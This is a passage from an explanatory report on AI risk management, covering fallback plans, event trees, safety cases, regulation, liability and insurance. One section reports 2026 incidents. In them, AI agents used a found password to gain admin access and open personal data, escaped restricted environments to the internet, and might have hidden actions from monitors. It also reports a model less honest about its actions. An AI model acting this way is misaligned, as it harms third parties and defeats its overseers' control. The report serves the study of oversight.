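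| What happens to past decisions? | Staff recheck every payment stopped since the decline began |

The person named to stop the system needs the authority to do so and must not lose a bonus for using it. This part of the plan is easy to neglect. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry publications, 30 sources reported gaps in organisation and skills, twice as many as reported missing data on outcomes.

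The fallback has to match the staff available. If the software handles 20,000 claims a week and staff can handle 2,000, they can't process every claim by hand. If they pay every claim instead, and 1% are fraudulent, they will pay about 200 fraudulent claims a week while the software is off. Managers should accept that cost in advance. They should also occasionally switch the software off for a day to test the fallback.

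Stopping the software does not help people it has already harmed. The running total helps show how far back to check, because the decline probably began after the last week in which the total was zero. In the example that was the second week, so staff would recheck payments stopped from the third week onwards. If the system stops 300 payments a week, that is 1,500 cases. The office should use its decision records to find these people and write to them, without waiting for them to appeal.

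### The training pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training only after AI agents had exceeded their limits. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed a similar pause at the end of the month. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed.

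Anthropic gave more details in its October filing for a stock-market listing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error had left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models accessed real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and opened someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had informed everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight. But a working trigger should have ended a 34-hour session much sooner.

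The filing also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. This was closer to a planned stop, because the company acted on a risk and not, as far as the report shows, on an actual theft.

OpenAI had to stop again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During this pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that some agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It said it had found no easy escape route that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

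OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which is a start on correcting past harm. The evidence that the repairs work comes mostly from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

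## Deciding how much risk to accept and who answers for it

OpenAI judged for itself that its repairs were good enough to resume training. Every organisation that runs an AI system makes a similar judgement, even if nobody writes it down, because safeguards never catch every error. Engineers call the risk that remains after all the safeguards the *residual risk*. Someone has to estimate it and decide whether it is acceptable, and the losses will fall on that person or on others.

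### Following errors through an event tree

An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever things can go well or badly. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to use such trees. It broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates.

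The same method works for a benefits office that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Staff review every decision, and some of the people affected appeal.

| Stage | If reviewers miss 60% of errors | If reviewers miss 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Still wrong after review | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Corrected on appeal (20% of those) | 2,400 | 3,600 |
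| Never corrected | 9,600 | 14,400 |

The second column might describe reviewers who repeat the model's errors because they read a summary it wrote. Each branch needs the miss rate for the errors that reach it. This includes appeals, since the errors left after review may be the hardest to notice.

The tree also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overturn. At a rate of 0.5%, there would be 4,900 of them.

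None of the inputs is exact. Suppose the office knows only that the system errs in 1% to 3% of decisions, that reviewers miss 40% to 90% of the errors, and that appeals correct 10% to 30% of the rest. The number of uncorrected errors could be from 2,800 to 24,300. Both extremes are unlikely, because each input would have to be at one end of its range at the same time. Analysts therefore often run a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to record how often each total occurs.

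Even a tree with such wide ranges can help to set priorities. Halving either the system's error rate or the share of errors that reviewers miss would halve the number of uncorrected errors. Doubling the share that appeals correct, from 20% to 40%, would only reduce the number from 9,600 to 7,200. This is the smallest of the three reductions anywhere within the ranges above, so the office can decide where to spend its money first without knowing the exact total.

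### Estimating harms that have not happened yet

*Probabilistic risk assessment* applies this kind of reasoning to whole systems. Besides event trees, it uses fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both require engineers to list possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this approach suits reactors much better than language models, which people use for an open-ended range of tasks and whose errors may be hard to recognise.

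The generators, lines and transformers in a power grid have known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing an AI system's risks to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They keep probabilistic risk assessment but replace exact probabilities with broad bands. An assessor may be unable to tell whether a chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 7,000 but still be fairly sure that it lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The assessor records the assumptions behind each band, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

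Other researchers do try to quantify the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $10 million a year. If AI tools caused fairly modest increases in three of the factors, to 120 groups, 15 attempts and a 7% success rate, the annual damage would grow two and a half times, to about $25 million.

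The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built nine such models. In seven, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. But the inputs were mostly judgements about what an AI system's scores on two cybersecurity tests would mean for real attacks. Nine human experts estimated these effects for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the answers for implausible values. Where the two could be compared, the language models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

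Jackson and colleagues, several of whom build such models, held a workshop with 22 experts on the value of the models' inputs. A benchmark can show that a capability exists, but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incidents are selectively reported, and the records rarely show what part AI played. Experts who understand both AI and the field in question are scarce, and replacing them with language models means using the technology being assessed to carry out part of the assessment.

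The models also tend to treat their inputs as independent. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and any pair may be correlated. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Because modellers can cover only some of the ways harm might occur, many models in effect give a lower bound on the total risk.

Nobody can check a model of AI-enabled catastrophes against past events, as insurers do with flood models, because those catastrophes have not happened. The benefits office, however, can measure every branch of its tree with random audits and planted errors. It would be wrong to dismiss the office's figure of 9,600 because the catastrophe models are speculative, or to trust those models because they use the same arithmetic.

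### Three ways to set the limit

Once the office has an estimate, it can compare that estimate with a fixed ceiling. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. A ceiling is easy to check and protects people no matter how profitable the system is. So far, AI law has specified severity more readily than probability. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but the definition includes no maximum probability.

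A ceiling can also do harm if it applies only to the software. Suppose the office allows 5,000 uncorrected errors per million decisions, and its clerks left 15,000 before it had any software. The software would exceed the ceiling with 9,600, and the office would return to the clerks' higher error rate. An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If half of the 9,600 errors affected a group of 50,000 claimants, nearly one in ten of them would suffer an uncorrected error, so a sensible ceiling would apply to each group as well as to the total.

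Cost–benefit analysis instead compares the price of each safeguard with the harm it prevents. Suppose an uncorrected error costs a claimant €300 on average, and a quick second check of every decision costs €1, or €1 million a year. If the second reviewers make independent mistakes, the two checks together miss 36% of errors. That leaves 5,760 uncorrected errors instead of 9,600 and saves claimants about €1.15 million, which is more than the check costs. If the reviewers often miss the same errors, and the two checks together miss 50%, the second check corrects only 1,600 more errors and saves €480,000, less than half its cost.

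But this calculation adds up money that belongs to different people. The office saves the €1 million, while claimants lose the €480,000. Losing €300 matters far more to someone without savings than to a ministry. A few people may also lose their homes, which the average would not show.

British safety law gives extra weight to the person at risk. Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an employer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. The test dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. If the office treated a cost as grossly disproportionate only above three times the benefit, it would have to pay €1 million to save claimants €480,000. The factor of three is an assumption here, and most of the argument would be about which factor to use.

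ALARP alone could allow a very dangerous activity to continue if every safety improvement were expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore also sets limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies to risks between these limits.

Adapting ALARP to AI, as the Alan Turing Institute's report suggests, is hard because AI developers often don't know how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A mine owner, by contrast, can usually estimate what a stronger roof support will achieve. For ordinary decisions that staff can audit, the best of these arrangements seems to be a maximum risk for every group, with ALARP applied below that limit. Cost–benefit analysis is still useful for choosing between safeguards that cost the same people money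 and protect the same people.

### When nobody knows the probability

All three methods require at least a rough probability, as does the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, object that for some systems no meaningful probability exists. With a fair die, we know the possible results and their chances. By contrast, people can foresee that somebody will trick a general-purpose language model into writing malicious software, but before release they have no basis for saying how likely that is. They also cannot list all the model's uses, so they don't know who will be exposed to the harm. Zanotti and colleagues call this *severe uncertainty*.

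Ryan Budish argues in *AI's Risky Business* (2021) that many of AI's harms are ambiguous and that regulation built around calculable risk is likely to neglect them.

Margot Kaminski goes further in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), arguing that treating AI's harms as risks is already a political choice. Regulators who take this approach tend to assume that people will use the technology and consider only how to make it safer. They favour countable harms over harms such as a loss of dignity. Because they work with totals, they also offer little to the individual who was harmed. For example, a regulator could approve the benefits office's 9,600 errors as a tolerable rate even if none of the people affected got their money back.

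One reply is that an office that switches the system on has accepted the risk, even if it refuses to estimate it. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "significant". The bands of Wisakanto and colleagues require even less knowledge. These are good arguments for estimating, but readers may still forget how the estimate was made. A guess of 1 in 10,000 can reach a minister with no mention of its uncertainty, just as a fraud score can reach a clerk.

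Zanotti and colleagues themselves offer a more practical answer. In *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) and their other paper, they divide risk into three parts, as disaster planners do. The *hazard* is the source of harm, such as an earthquake. *Exposure* is the people and property within its reach, and *vulnerability* is how badly it would harm them. A town can't prevent an earthquake, but it can reduce exposure by limiting building in the danger zone, and vulnerability by reinforcing what is there.

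An organisation can often reduce exposure and vulnerability without knowing the probability of failure, as the online shop does with its daily cap on automatic refunds. A benefits office can start with 1,000 claimants instead of a million, or keep paying benefits while it investigates. If the worst outcome is severe and irreversible and no such measure is available, an unknown probability is a reason to hold back from using the system.

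Addressing Kaminski's point about individuals requires rights to contest decisions and claim compensation alongside the risk assessment, not just a better estimate. The EU provides some of both. It also bans a few uses of AI outright, but for most high-risk systems its law covers only how they are run, not whether they should exist.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer has to show that the system is safe, which is harder than reporting that tests found no problem.

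For the benefits office, the main claim might be that the system leaves no more than 10,000 errors uncorrected per million decisions. It would depend on further claims, each with its own evidence:

- The system errs in at most 2% of decisions, according to random audits.
- Reviewers miss at most 60% of those errors, according to tests with planted errors.
- Appeals correct at least a fifth of the rest, according to a follow-up of audited cases.
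- Monitoring would reveal a decline within weeks, according to a trial with simulated drift.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to dispute. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for such arguments and do not want either to replace the other.

An argument that needs several uncertain claims to be true is weaker than any one of those claims. If the office is 95% confident in each of four independent claims, it can be only about 81% confident that all four are true. With ten claims, it would need to be about 99.5% confident in each to reach 95% overall. The claims may also not be independent, and several could fail together if, for instance, they relied on the same faulty audit.

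A more serious objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find the evidence they are looking for. A contribution to the online discussion *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns of this motivated reasoning. For example, in 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", and that a careful job would have revealed the danger.

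In the same online discussion, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. He says, for example, that writing a safety case would force a developer to consider a problem too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the University of York's research on safety assurance and calls for a rethink of the foundations of AI developers' safety cases.

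After its agents' escapes, OpenAI set out in late September 2026 how to make a safety case for training a new model. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the proposal would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but that he did not know whether it would be enough. A safety case for training is unusual because the finished model does not exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier models and from tests of the barriers around the new one.

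OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the resulting procedure. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before its public release. During training, when the company is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

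Testing, and possibly the reviews, led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to press on without permission. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and judges it. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both are parts of the same organisation. In Britain, a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse it a licence. A safety case that no outsider can reject gives the public much less assurance.

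### What the rules require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its lifetime. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis as monitoring data come in. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand.

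The provider must then judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 sets no numerical threshold, and the provider makes the first judgement. The article also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. It does not cover whether a benefits office should score its claimants at all, which fits Kaminski's criticism. Article 27 partly fills this gap by requiring public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

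According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the EU has postponed the Article 9 requirement for a risk management system, so it will apply on the same dates as the rules on logs and instructions. The original date was August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Legal force | What happens to residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider must judge it acceptable |
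| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Any organisation | Voluntary | The organisation documents it and sets its own tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Any organisation | Voluntary | The organisation compares it with its own criteria |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | US banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable | Users should know the model's limitations and monitor its performance |
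| SS1/23 (2023) | UK banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectation | The board sets how much model risk it will accept |

The framework from NIST, the US standards institute, groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it should also document the risks they cannot measure, which is a sensible response to Zanotti and colleagues' objection. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, to AI. Under either, an organisation could still set itself a very high limit for acceptable risk.

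On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7, a letter that American bank supervisors had used for 15 years. The agencies retained "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent and influential enough to get a model changed. They also ask banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. The guidance does not create enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

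A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models in detail, including ordinary credit scores and conventional models that predict defaults, but a bank that lets an agent handle loan applications has to work out its own controls. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the agencies plan a separate request for information on AI. The guidance also leaves out fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them, even though a simple calculation can do serious damage, as Robodebt showed.

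SS1/23, which the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied since May 2024, uses a broader definition of a model that includes systems with qualitative output, so a language model can fall within it. It also makes the board responsible for the overall framework. Assigning responsibility is useful well beyond banking, because people tend to change a limit when it becomes inconvenient if no named person has approved it.

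### Who pays for the errors that remain

The 9,600 people bear the loss themselves unless the law shifts it to someone else. To win a negligence claim, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant was careless and caused harm of a kind a reasonable person could have foreseen.

Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opaque AI undermines legal tests of intent and causation. If even the developers can't tell how a system reaches its decisions, a court may be unable to say what they intended or should have foreseen. He rejects strict liability, under which a developer would pay regardless of fault, because he fears it would stifle innovation and shut out small firms. He instead proposes a sliding scale, on which courts would relax the tests when a system is opaque or works without supervision, and keep the traditional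 ones when it is transparent or a person supervises it.

The main reply is that AI causes harm through human choices, which courts know how to judge. In Fargo, people decided to seek a warrant without checking where Angela Lipps had been. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its information was accurate.

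Foreseeability also requires less than Bathaee's argument suggests. A defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. An office that has measured its error rate can therefore foresee that some of its decisions will be wrong. But measuring errors also gives future claimants evidence, which may tempt a firm not to measure them. Courts can remove that temptation by asking what the firm should have known.

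If supervision brings back the stricter traditional tests, as Bathaee proposes, a firm could protect itself by employing reviewers who approve everything. A court that adopted his scale would need evidence that the supervision worked.

Causation is hard to prove when a system merely raises an existing risk. Suppose 15 in 1,000 patients with a certain disease used to die because doctors missed it, and the figure rises to 20 after a hospital introduces faulty scan-reading software. If the software saved nobody and added five deaths, there is a 25% chance that it caused any given one of the 20 deaths. A court that requires a probability above 50% would compensate none of the families, even though the software caused five of the deaths. Records of what the software showed for each patient might identify those five.

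The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely. But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, not a wrongly refused loan or benefit, so Marta would have to rely on other law. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

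### What insurers will cover

Organisations can pass part of their liability to an insurer. Insurance works well when losses are frequent enough to estimate and do not all occur together, but AI losses may not meet either condition. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the firms rent the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer can expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is €10 million a year in both cases, but a €1 billion year could bankrupt the insurer.

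Some insurers have therefore withdrawn cover for AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a report in which Gallagher Re and MIT found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The number of lawsuits started very low, so its growth is a poor guide to how much anyone will have to pay, but a firm should check what its policy covers before relying on it.

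Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These insurers have to know the tool's error rate at the start and how to measure a decline, so a firm that has done its own audits is easier to insure.

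Liability insurance protects the firm that buys it. The insurer pays only when the firm owes someone compensation, so a person whose benefit was wrongly stopped receives nothing from the insurer if they have no legal claim or never learn of the error.
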